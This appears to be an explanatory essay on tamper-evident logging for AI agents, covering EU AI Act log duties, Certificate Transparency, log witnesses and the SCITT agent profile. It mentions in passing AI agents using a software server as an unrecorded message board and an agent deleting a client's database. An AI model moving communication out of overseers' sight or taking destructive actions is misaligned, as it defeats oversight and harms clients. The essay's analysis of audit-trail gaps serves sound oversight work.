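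But a regulator can punish a missing record only if it learns that the record should exist. The recipient of a text message may have kept a copy, so the regulator may be able to check a firm's archive against the recipient's phone. Regulators can also encourage firms to confess. Three of the 26 firms penalized in August 2024 paid less because they had reported themselves, according to the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024). A month later, Qatalyst Partners paid no penalty after it reported its violations and took steps to correct them. This leniency makes sense when the regulator has no reliable way to find the missing messages itself.

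Any action that an agent's harness does not record is like a trader's call on a private phone. Write-once storage would have preserved the incomplete SWE-agent records in Dai and colleagues' test without filling in what was missing. An agent is in principle easier to supervise than a trader, because its operator can force all its traffic through a recorded gateway and block everything else. But this takes care, as OpenAI found when its agents used a software server as a message board.

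## Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

Rule 17a-4 covers an AI agent's emails only because it covers everyone's. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs specifically from AI systems, but only from those it classes as high-risk. As of December 2026, this requirement has not taken effect.

The Act divides the operator's role between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. One company can be both. If a retailer screens job applicants with software developed and sold by another firm, that firm is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

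### Which systems, and from when

Most high-risk systems fall under one of two lists. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, in which AI performs a safety function. Many agents fall under neither. For example, the maintenance agent that deleted the client's database would not normally count as high-risk, and a hacking test like ExploitGym is not a listed use.

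The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It did not change the wording of the logging articles.

Many systems will remain exempt after the rules start, because those already on the market don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of that type and model. If a provider launches hiring software in November 2027 and never redesigns it, a retailer that buys it in 2029 has no duty under the Act to keep the software's logs.

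### What the articles require

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. A system must be able to log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, or help the deployer monitor its use. These purposes do not include settling disputes with people the system has affected.

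For most systems, the article does not specify what a log entry must contain. Logs for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The article has no such list for hiring systems, so their logs may not show whether a recruiter reviewed a score or which recruiter did.

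Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26 (European Commission) sets the same condition for deployers. Unless other law provides otherwise, both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law requires.

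The condition about control could leave gaps. If the hiring software runs on the provider's servers, the retailer may have no logs. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, calls it "fragile" for a deployer to rely solely on its supplier's logs, because the system may outlast the contract. If a model supplier holds a log that neither the provider nor the retailer can retrieve, it is unclear whether either of them must keep it. The provider must have a written agreement with its suppliers covering information and technical access. That agreement would be a sensible place to deal with logs, but the Act does not specifically require it to mention them.

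Sometimes both companies control a log of the same event, so an investigator can compare the two records, but the Act does not require two copies.

### Does the Act require tamper evidence?

Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not mention hash chains, signatures, separately held keys, outside custodians or anchoring, and they do not require non-erasable storage. The duty to keep logs presumably means keeping them as the system generated them, so a company that edited its logs would probably break the law. But the articles give outsiders no way to detect the edits.

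The Act can reasonably be read as implicitly requiring logs to be protected from tampering. Article 12 calls for a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, and a log that anyone can edit provides little traceability. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how they work. Together, these articles give good grounds for requiring protection against intruders but weak grounds for requiring protection against the provider or deployer, which is not an unauthorised third party on its own system.

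*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for agents with hash chains and optional signatures. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logging capabilities to conform to "recognized standards or common specifications". The adopted article contains no such sentence, but the Commission's 2021 proposal did, which may explain the mistake.

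The draft's compliance checklist has other errors. It applies the list for biometric systems to every high-risk system and cites a fourth paragraph of an article that has only three. It presents independent recording as a way to meet an Article 12 requirement for "enforcement evidence", but Article 12 contains no such requirement. It also gives August 2026 as the starting date, although the draft appeared almost four weeks after the EU published the postponement.

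The engineering advice in Sharif's draft is better than its reading of the law. Sharif recommends that, above a basic level of trust, a component independent of the agent should write the records and sign them with its own key. The draft also recommends that someone other than the agent's operator run the append-only copy. A company that followed this advice would have much stronger evidence than the Act requires.

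### The missing standards

Technical standards could supply some of what the Act leaves out. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the Act's matching requirements. The two most relevant projects are prEN 18229-1, a European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on AI system logging. Both were still drafts in 2025, and the EU cited the late arrival of standards as a reason for the postponement.

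Sharif asserts that hash chaining meets a record-integrity requirement in prEN 18229-1. This is weak evidence of what the standard will require, because Sharif's draft also wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, which a different standard covers. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, so even if the final text called for tamper evidence, a provider could try to show compliance with Article 12 in another way.

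For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance before the system goes on sale, and nobody else has to check it.

### How authorities can get the logs

Under Article 21, providers must give a national authority access to the logs they control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain records through the authority that supervises the AI system. They also keep any powers they have under other laws to ask a company for records directly.

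The July 2026 amendment adds detailed powers for the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. During an inspection, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal records. The Office can order a company to keep all the data needed to assess compliance, and can appoint outside experts. If a company refuses an inspection, the Office can impose daily penalties.

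These powers go well beyond what METR had at OpenAI, where the investigators could only ask. But a retention order preserves a log only in its present state, so any earlier edits remain.

Providers must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, as Brömme notes. A breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination, can qualify even if there is no physical harm. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first and then the authorities. This helps the provider fix a dangerous fault quickly, but it also gives advance notice to a company that may be to blame. Until the provider has told the authorities, the Act forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, but this prohibition does not specifically mention the logs.

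### An applicant who complains after eight months

Suppose a retailer's hiring system, launched in early 2028, rejects an applicant on 10 March of that year. The applicant suspects discrimination and complains to an authority on 10 November.

| Record | Who holds it | Must it still exist on 10 November? |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the screening | The provider, the retailer or both, depending on who controls it | Not if six months was long enough for the system's purpose |
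| Technical documentation | The provider | Yes, for ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Recruiters' notes | The retailer | Not under the AI Act |
| Application and rejection email | The applicant | No, but the applicant probably kept them |

The six-month minimum ended on 10 September. The authority could argue that a hiring log should be kept for as long as an applicant can bring a claim, although the Act does not link the two periods. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, while the limit in France is five years. A retailer that deleted the log in September would therefore have a good defence in Germany and a weaker one in France.

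If the log is gone, the authority can read how the provider designed the system, but not what the system did with this application. Under Article 86, the applicant can also demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which the retailer would have to write without the main record of what happened.

If the log survives and reads "score 38, reviewed by recruiter, rejected", the authority could run the same application through the system again. A score of 38 would support the log, provided that the software has not changed since March and gives consistent results. If the provider has updated the software, the new score would be weak evidence of the old one.

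Running the system again cannot show whether a recruiter reviewed the application. The retailer could have added those words in October. If the provider hosts the software, its server logs might show whether anyone opened the application, and the provider has less reason than the retailer to lie about that. But the provider also has a stake in the outcome, because it could lose a customer and face questions about its product. Without trusting either company, the authority could establish little more than what the applicant sent and when the rejection arrived.

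If the provider built both the hiring system and its underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the provider, while a national authority would still supervise the retailer.

### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

A hiring log contains personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it too. The GDPR prohibits keeping personal data longer than necessary and, in many cases, gives people a right to have it erased. The AI Act does not override the GDPR, and Articles 19 and 26 of the Act expressly let data protection law change the retention period.

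For the first six months, the duty to keep logs usually conflicts little with the right to erasure, because the GDPR allows a company to refuse to erase data it is legally required to keep. After that, the company needs another justification for keeping the log, such as defending itself against a possible claim. A cautious company may well delete the log as soon as it can, and the applicant would have trouble proving that it did so to hide something.

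The GDPR also lets a person who needs data for a legal claim require a company to keep it, even when the company no longer needs it. The retailer must tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system, which gives them a chance to make this request in time, but few are likely to know that they can.

Erasing an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps its number, time and digest but not its content, so that a verifier can still follow the chain. However, a dishonest company could destroy an inconvenient entry and record the reason as a privacy request. The verifier would know that an entry had been removed, but would need the request itself to check the reason.

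The remaining digest may also reveal what the company was supposed to erase. If an entry contains only an applicant's number and a score from 0 to 100, anyone who knows the number and format can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to each entry before hashing prevents this if the company keeps the value secret and destroys it along with the entry.

### Should someone else hold the logs?

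Privacy is the best reason to leave the logs with providers and deployers. An outside custodian of hiring logs would hold details of thousands of people who never dealt with it. The logs may also reveal how a provider scores candidates, which the provider may regard as a trade secret. Cost is another reason, especially for small companies. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists proof of log retention among the things small companies are likely to lack.

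Companies that breach their duties as providers or deployers can also be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Those that give authorities misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, again whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures in each case. These fines give an honest company a good reason to keep its logs in order, but they deter a company less if it expects nobody to be able to tell an edited log from a genuine one.

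Privacy and trade secrets are strong reasons not to hand over complete logs, but much weaker reasons not to hand over digests. If the retailer had sent an outsider one Merkle root a day, the root from March would show that the words "reviewed by recruiter" were added later.

A digest would not have helped if the retailer had lawfully deleted the log in September. A retention period that matched the time limit for bringing a claim would matter more to this applicant than who held the digests.

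## Certificate Transparency: a public log checked by outsiders

The EU AI Act does not require companies to give outsiders even a digest of their logs. By contrast, since 2018, Chrome and Apple's platforms have rejected new website certificates unless the issuer has submitted them to public logs. This system, Certificate Transparency, is the best-known example of a transparency log, a public append-only log that lets outsiders detect if its operator alters past entries.

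### How false certificates went unseen

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. When someone visits google.com, the browser checks that a certificate authority it trusts has signed the site's certificate. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can normally issue a certificate for any site. Google therefore used to have no way of knowing if an authority it had never dealt with issued a certificate for google.com.

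In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July issued the first of many false certificates. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the ones it knew about, but kept the breach secret. It had missed one for google.com, which somebody used to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar acknowledged the breach only after a user in Iran got a certificate warning when trying to log in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* says the attack led to DigiNotar's bankruptcy.

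DigiNotar's own records could not show how many false certificates existed. *Black Tulip* (2012), the investigation report by the security firm Fox-IT, lists 531 but warns that there may be more. The intruder had full control of all eight servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar generally kept the log files on those servers, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out false certificates. The intruder could also have made certificates that looked almost identical to genuine ones. As a result, nobody could rely on any certificate from those servers, including the ones the Dutch government used.

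### From submission to monitoring

Three Google engineers described a remedy. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out a protocol for logging certificates publicly, so that anyone can audit the authorities. For a shop that wants a certificate for its website, the process normally works like this:

1. The authority checks that the shop controls the site's address and prepares a certificate.
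2. It submits a preliminary version to at least two logs.
3. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the public log within a set time. Google allows a newer type of log one minute at most.
4. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the shop.
5. Each operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and publishes a signed tree head, which states the tree's size, its root and the time.
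6. Monitoring services download the new entries and alert the shop to any certificate that names its site.
7. When a customer visits, the browser checks the authority's signature and the timestamps. If the timestamps are missing, the connection fails.

The browser checks only the promise, because fetching an inclusion proof for every connection would slow browsing. Anyone who has a timestamp can ask for the proof later. If the operator cannot supply it, Laurie and colleagues treat the failure as evidence that the log is not working correctly.

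The shop, not the log's operator, has to judge whether a certificate is legitimate, because the shop knows which certificates it ordered. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but Certificate Transparency makes it hard to use that certificate in secret. DigiNotar's intruder would have had to either put the google.com certificate in the log, where Google could see it, or have browsers reject it.

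### Proving that a log has only grown

After downloading a log's first four entries, a monitor can use a consistency proof to check that the operator has not changed them since, without downloading them again.

Suppose the log has four entries and a Merkle root, d1234, built as in the earlier example. The monitor saves the signed tree head, "size 4, root 8b20". Two more certificates then arrive, and the operator signs a new head, "size 6, root c3d7".

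| Part of the tree | Entries covered | Made from | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1234, the old root | 1 to 4 | d12 and d34 | 8b20 |
| d56 | 5 and 6 | d5 and d6 | 41fa |
| New root | 1 to 6 | d1234 and d56 | c3d7 |

The consistency proof is a single digest, 41fa. The monitor joins its saved root, 8b20, to 41fa and hashes the result. If the hash matches the new root, c3d7, the first four entries are unchanged.

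Now suppose the operator has replaced entry two. The first four entries then have a different digest, say 5e96, and the new root is 90bd. To pass the check, the operator would need a digest that gives 90bd when joined to 8b20 and hashed. Finding one is impractical because it would mean producing two inputs with the same digest.

This case is simple because four entries fill a complete tree, so the old root remains a node in the new tree. If the log instead grows from six entries to eight, the old root, c3d7, appears nowhere in the new tree. The operator sends three digests: d1234, d56 and d78. The monitor first joins and hashes d1234 and d56, which should give the old root. It then joins and hashes d56 and d78 to get d5678, and joins and hashes d1234 and d5678, which should give the new root. If both results match, the new tree contains the old entries unchanged. For a log of a million entries,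 a consistency proof needs only about twenty digests.

### One key, two histories

A consistency proof shows someone who has seen two tree heads that the later one extends the earlier one, but it cannot show that anyone else received the same tree heads. The operator holds the log's signing key, so it can sign two versions of the log that differ from entry four onward and show them to different people.

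| | Version for Google's monitor | Version for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Root at size 4 | 8b20 | 8b20 |
| Entry 5 | A bakery's certificate | A false certificate for google.com |
| Entry 6 | A school's certificate | A school's certificate |
| Root at size 6 | c3d7 | 2a6f |
| Operator's signature | Valid | Valid |
| Consistency with size 4 | Passes | Passes |

This is equivocation, or a split view. If Google and the victim compare tree heads of the same size, they will have two different signed roots, which prove that the operator equivocated. If the sizes differ, they can ask for a consistency proof between the heads, which the operator cannot produce. To avoid detection, the operator must permanently prevent the two audiences from comparing tree heads, because no later version of the log can extend both histories.

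Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority that also ran a log, accidentally produced a split view by using the log's real signing key for testing. The problem came to light in May 2016, and Izenpe eventually lost its status as a log operator, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*.

A dishonest operator can deceive a browser without a second tree by signing a timestamp and never adding the certificate, because the browser checks only the timestamps. Google's main defence is to require timestamps from more than one log. Its *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* normally requires two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one. At least two of the timestamps must come from different operators, so hiding a false certificate takes two dishonest operators or two stolen keys.

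That works only if the operators are separate. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires new operators to assert that they are organisationally independent of the existing ones, and to report any change. Google also tests whether each log looks the same to every observer. Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* explains that submitting test certificates and looking for them in the logs catches only honest faults, because colluding operators can publish the test certificates and hide a different one. A better check is to take timestamps that browsers have received and look for the matching certificates in the logs.

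Another remedy is for browsers and monitors to exchange the tree heads they have seen, which engineers call gossip. One comparison across the two audiences would expose a split view. It is difficult to arrange on the web, partly because evidence of which certificates a browser has seen can reveal which sites its user visits. Sigsum, a free software project for transparency logs, uses log witnesses to avoid having to deploy such an exchange. (Publishing the root on a public blockchain is another way to give everyone the same one.)

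### How many witnesses must be corrupt

A log witness is an outside party that adds its own signature, called a cosignature, to a log's current tree head after checking that the head extends the last one the witness signed. The witness needs to store only the latest head and does not check the contents of the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate.

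The user's software accepts an entry only if it comes with an inclusion proof and enough cosignatures. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, mentions three out of five witnesses as a simple rule. A false history can pass if enough of the five are corrupt or have lost their keys, and how many is enough depends on what the log's operator is trying to do.

Suppose all five witnesses have cosigned the head for six entries, and the operator then wants to replace entry two. Honest witnesses will refuse to cosign the new head because the new tree does not extend the old one, so the operator needs three corrupt witnesses.

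A split view is easier, because it takes only one corrupt witness. Suppose all five witnesses have cosigned the head for four entries. The operator sends the true version of entries five and six to witnesses A and B, and a false version to C and D. These four are honest, and they all cosign because each receives a valid extension of what it signed before. If witness E is corrupt and cosigns both versions, each version has the three cosignatures it needs. If E were honest too, the split would fail, because five witnesses cannot form two separate groups of three.

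If there are n witnesses, users require k cosignatures and monitors require m, a log can show users and monitors conflicting histories only if at least k + m − n witnesses sign both. At least that many must therefore be corrupt.

| Witnesses | Users require | Monitors require | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
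| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

The last row comes from *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, where Valsorda warns that if users accept three of ten witnesses, monitors need to see eight. With seven, the operator could show one version of the log to three witnesses and another to the other seven, without corrupting any of them.

A higher threshold makes collusion harder but the log easier to interrupt. If users require four of five witnesses, two failures are enough to stop new entries. If the monitors wait for all five instead, they provide the same protection against a split view without affecting users, but a monitor would have to investigate whenever a witness was offline.

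Valsorda's claim that users are protected unless "a quorum of witnesses is colluding with the log" is true of a rewrite but overstates the protection against a split view. In his own example, his organisation, Geomys, runs a keyserver, where people look up each other's encryption keys, and logs every key. The software requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, run by Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys. Geomys could show one history to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, and cosign both, so that each had the two cosignatures required. Anyone comparing the heads held by those two witnesses would catch it, and there is no sign that Geomys has done this. But requiring both outside witnesses would be safer than accepting any two of the three.

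### Who runs the witnesses

Several organisations ran witnesses in 2025 and 2026, but many were for testing. The Witness Network, a shared project, collects public witnesses and maintains an open list of logs for them to cover. Google has development and staging witnesses (staging is the last trial before live service) but is still preparing its production one. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that its testing and staging witnesses are running but gives no launch date for the production version. Geomys also runs a staging witness, and *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that it has "decent odds of encountering bugs".

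Multiple witnesses can still depend on a single organisation. Transparency.dev describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small purpose-built machines that trusted custodians look after. This spreads the physical risk, but Google's TrustFabric team operates the whole network, and Transparency.dev acknowledges that only one organisation's reputation stands behind it. Sigsum has a policy for production use with three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis, but Rudberg points out that all three companies have the same parent company.

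Capacity is less of a problem. IPng Networks has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second, so a company that wanted witnesses for its agent log could probably find some. Finding several with no owner, supplier or customer in common would be harder.

Chrome's certificate policy does not require cosignatures, so witnesses do not yet protect ordinary browsing. This may change, since Transparency.dev has released log software that can publish cosigned tree heads, and *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new kind of certificate with public logging built in.

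### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The logs have exposed serious failures by authorities. In 2017 they showed that Symantec, a large US authority, had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, and all the major platforms later stopped trusting it. A smaller case from 2025 better shows how much depends on someone reading the logs.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that helps devices find websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused them. Fina also said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

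The certificates were in public logs, but more than 18 months passed before anyone reported a problem. Cloudflare runs logs itself and sells a monitoring service, yet its system did not send alerts for certificates that name a numerical address. Cloudflare had also not switched on alerts for all its own sites, because there were too many to review. On 2 and 3 September 2025, its staff misjudged two private reports of the problem. Zhang (2025) then described the certificates in *Incident Report*, a post to a public mailing list, and Cloudflare replied about half an hour later. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, began blocking the certificates that day. Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

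Cloudflare calls the detection lucky, because nothing forced Fina to log the certificates. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, and most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 does not check for logging. A dishonest authority could have left the certificates out of the logs.

Google has since tightened its rules for the authorities that Chrome trusts, requiring them to record every website certificate in at least one log by 15 June 2026. DigiCert, a large US authority, applied this to its test certificates too. The rule would not have covered Fina, which was outside Chrome's programme.

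### A log that may have lost its key

On 2 May 2020 an intruder broke into the system that managed CT2, one of DigiCert's logs. Rowley (2020) announced the break-in for DigiCert the next day in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*. The intruder had used a newly disclosed flaw in Salt, a tool for managing servers, and could have requested the log's signing key. Rowley doubted this had happened, because the intruder was openly running other software and did not seem to have noticed the key. But DigiCert had no proof either way, so it assumed the key was compromised, stopped adding entries and asked for the log to be removed from the list of trusted logs. DigiCert's other logs ran on separate systems.

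A thief with the key could have signed timestamps for certificates that nobody had logged. But Chrome would have accepted a false certificate only if a trusted authority had signed it and another log had also timestamped it. O'Brien (2020) explains in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome requires several timestamps so that one bad log is not catastrophic.

Google retired the log effective 19 May. Its timestamps on existing certificates still counted towards the total, but each certificate also needed one from a log that Chrome still trusted. Every affected certificate had one, so no website stopped working. Removing the log completely would have broken millions of certificates.

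The cutoff for accepting CT2's timestamps fell on 4 May, nearly a day after the break-in. The second log provided the protection, and an earlier cutoff would have added none, because someone with the key can put any time in a timestamp.

The browser's list of logs therefore needs as much care as the logs themselves. In 2026 Google warned about apps that use old, frozen lists. These lists include two stand-in logs whose keys are freely available, so any certificate can pass the check without being logged. Chrome stops enforcing the logging requirement if its copy of the list is more than 70 days old.

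### Applying the model to agents

Certificate Transparency works because an unlogged certificate is of little use in a browser that checks for logging. An agent's action, however, can take effect without being logged. In the invented deletion case, the database server deletes the orders even if the company leaves the command out of the log.

Where another system controls an action, that system can refuse to proceed without proof that the action was logged. Google keeps a transparency log of software packages written in the programming language Go, and the standard tool for downloading them checks for an inclusion proof each time. Similarly, a client could set up its database to reject any deletion request that didn't include a proof from a witnessed log. Collecting cosignatures adds less than a second in Valsorda's keyserver. That would be a minor delay before deleting a database, but it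 would badly slow an agent that reads thousands of files if every read needed a proof. The check also wouldn't help with actions on the company's own machines, where the company could switch it off. Proposals such as SCITT offer signed receipts for agent records, but these prevent unlogged actions only if some system refuses to proceed without a receipt.

This approach also requires someone who can recognise a false entry and has a reason to look for it. Google knows which certificates it ordered, and it loses users' trust if someone impersonates it. A rejected job applicant may not know that an AI system was involved. Approvals are more promising than most agent records, because the client knows what its own engineers approved. If the company had to publish every claimed approval in a log that the client monitored, the client could spot the false "Approval: client's engineer" as soon as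 it appeared. Cloudflare's experience suggests that the client would need reliable alerts as well as access to the log.

A more basic difference is that a certificate log contains the certificate itself, the same object the browser checks, while an entry in an agent log only describes an event. Witnesses would cosign a false description as they would any other entry.

Agent records are also often confidential, unlike certificates. The keyserver has a similar problem, because a public list of its users' email addresses would attract spam. Its log therefore contains only a disguised form of each address and a digest of each key. To check for false keys, a user asks the server for the original keys and compares their digests with the log. The check fails if the log has a digest under the user's address and the server doesn't supply the matching key. Valsorda notes that a key lost by accident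 would look the same as a malicious key that the operator refused to show. A company could keep its agent log the same way, publishing only digests. Any entry about the client that it could not produce on request would count against the company.

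## An outside custodian for agent records: the SCITT proposal

Certificate Transparency logs accept only certificates. SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, extends the same approach to any signed statement. Its designers mainly had statements about software in mind, such as a supplier's signed list of a program's components. An Internet-Draft from April 2026 applies it to AI agents. The operator signs a record of each important action, and an outside party called the evidence custodian keeps the records in an append-only log.

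### Registering a statement

SCITT comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define three main roles. An issuer signs a statement, a transparency service logs it, and a relying party checks it later. When a software supplier submits its component list, the service takes these steps:

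1. It checks the supplier's signature and identity.
2. It applies its registration policy, a set of conditions that it must itself publish in the log.
3. It adds the statement to the log.
4. It returns a receipt, which contains an inclusion proof and the service's own signature.

Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt, even offline. The supplier can register the same statement with several services and collect a receipt from each. If the list is confidential, the supplier can register just a digest of it.

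A receipt proves that the issuer signed the statement and that the service logged it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register false statements, or register some statements and hold back others. They advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This rule works well for software, because a buyer can refuse to install a package that comes without one. It is less useful for records of past events, because the person harmed may not know that a record is missing.

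The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. According to slides for the working group's July meeting (IETF, 2026), the receipt format became a standard on 30 June. The interface for submitting statements had been approved and was in final editing in late November. With the main work nearly finished, the group discussed whether to wind down or take on new topics, of which it had many. The group's status page, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, then listed 39 related drafts, 15 with "agent" in the title.

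### From a payment to a receipt

One of the 15, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), is a profile, meaning a set of rules for applying a general standard to a particular purpose. It makes the operator the issuer and the evidence custodian the transparency service. The relying party may be an auditor, a regulator, an insurer or someone who did business with the operator. In the April version, which Emirdag revised in October, every "material action" must produce exactly one record.

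Suppose the software company from the deletion case also runs an agent that pays the client's suppliers. At 10:00:00 the agent pays a supplier £2,400. The agent's chain already has records 0 to 40, so this payment becomes record 41.

1. The company's recording software captures the payment at 10:00:01. It notes the agent, the operator, the type of action and the outcome, along with digests of what the agent received and produced.
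2. It replaces the supplier's account number with a marker.
3. It hashes the record to get a content digest, c_41, and then computes the chain digest.
4. The company signs the record with its private key.
5. It submits the record to the custodian at 10:00:03.
6. The custodian checks the record, adds it to the log and returns a receipt.

The chain digest in step three is

h_41 = H(c_41 ‖ h_40 ‖ t ‖ a)

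Here t is the time of the action and a is the agent's identifier. These values and both digests also appear in the record's header, so the custodian can check the chain without reading the record itself.

| What the custodian checks | What it needs to find for this payment |
|---|---|
| Signature and identity | The company's registered key signed the record, which names the agent and the operator |
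| Hash chain | The record contains h_40, the chain digest of the last record in the log |
| Sequence number | The number is 41 |
| Time order | The action came no later than its capture, and the capture came within 300 seconds of submission |
| Redaction | The record has at least one redaction receipt, which the profile requires for payments |

If any check fails, the custodian must reject the record. Otherwise it issues a receipt, signed with its own key, that gives the record's identifier, the number 41, the digest h_41 and the time of admission.

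### Checking the payment later

In September the supplier complains that it never received the money, and the client's auditor obtains record 41. To verify the record under Emirdag's procedure, the auditor recomputes its content digest and chain digest, checks the company's signature, and confirms that its number is one higher than the previous record's. A record that passes all four checks counts as "VERIFIED".

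None of these steps checks the custodian's signature. The company could write a second chain in which record 41 shows a different amount, sign it, and pass all four. The auditor therefore needs a fifth step to check that the custodian's receipt is genuine and contains the same h_41. Emirdag calls the receipt the main item to present in an audit or in court, so he presumably assumes that someone will check it. Leaving that check out of the procedure is a serious omission, because it is the only check that depends on anyone outside the company.

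Ordinary SCITT software may not be able to check these receipts because they use the chain digest in place of a standard inclusion proof. Emirdag leaves the standard receipt format to a later revision. Emirdag describes the chain digest as giving the same guarantee as a Merkle proof, but it is less convenient when the log is long.

The profile requires operators to sign with ECDSA on the P-256 curve, a scheme that Valsorda suspects is no longer safe. Emirdag plans to add post-quantum signatures later.

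### Redaction receipts

When the company removes the account number, it adds a redaction receipt to the record. The receipt contains the name of the field, the digest of the original value, the policy that required the redaction, and the time. The company redacts before it signs, so the custodian never receives the number itself.

The supplier can still use the redacted record by hashing its own account number and comparing the result with the digest in record 41. If they match, the company recorded a payment to that account. If they don't, the company may have paid someone else, or it may have stored the number with a space in it, which changes the digest.

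The protection for the account number is weak, however. The companion specification, *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026), describes the digest as a plain SHA-256 hash of the original value. A UK account number has eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities, and a laptop can hash them all in minutes. The custodian, or an intruder in its systems, could recover the number that way. Adding a secret random value before hashing would prevent this, as with the hiring logs, but the supplier then couldn't check anything until the company revealed that value.

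The company can also redact more than it needs to. The custodian checks that a payment record has a redaction receipt but doesn't check whether the redaction was justified. In the deletion case, the company could redact the field that shows who approved the command and later claim to have lost the original. A contract could deal with this by making any failure to produce a redacted value count against the company, much like a missing key in Geomys's keyserver.

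### How independent the custodian must be

Emirdag defines the custodian as a party other than the operator, "without financial or operational interest in the Agent's behaviour". Emirdag considers the protection against tampering void if one organisation fills both roles. The requirements are much clearer about administration and keys than about ownership and money.

| | What the April version requires | What it leaves open |
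|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The custodian is not the operator | Whether the two may share a parent company or investors |
| Administration | The custodian runs the log, and nobody can delete, change or reorder the records in it | Who inspects the custodian |
| Keys | The custodian signs receipts with its own key | How an outsider can confirm that the operator has no access to that key |
| Payment | The custodian has no financial interest in the agent's behaviour | Who pays the custodian, and whether a fee from the operator counts as such an interest |

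The last question matters most in practice. A custodian that charges the software company a flat fee earns the same whether the agent behaves well or badly, so it arguably meets the definition. But if its records help the client win a large claim against the software company, the custodian may lose that company as a customer. Auditors have the same conflict because the companies they audit pay them.

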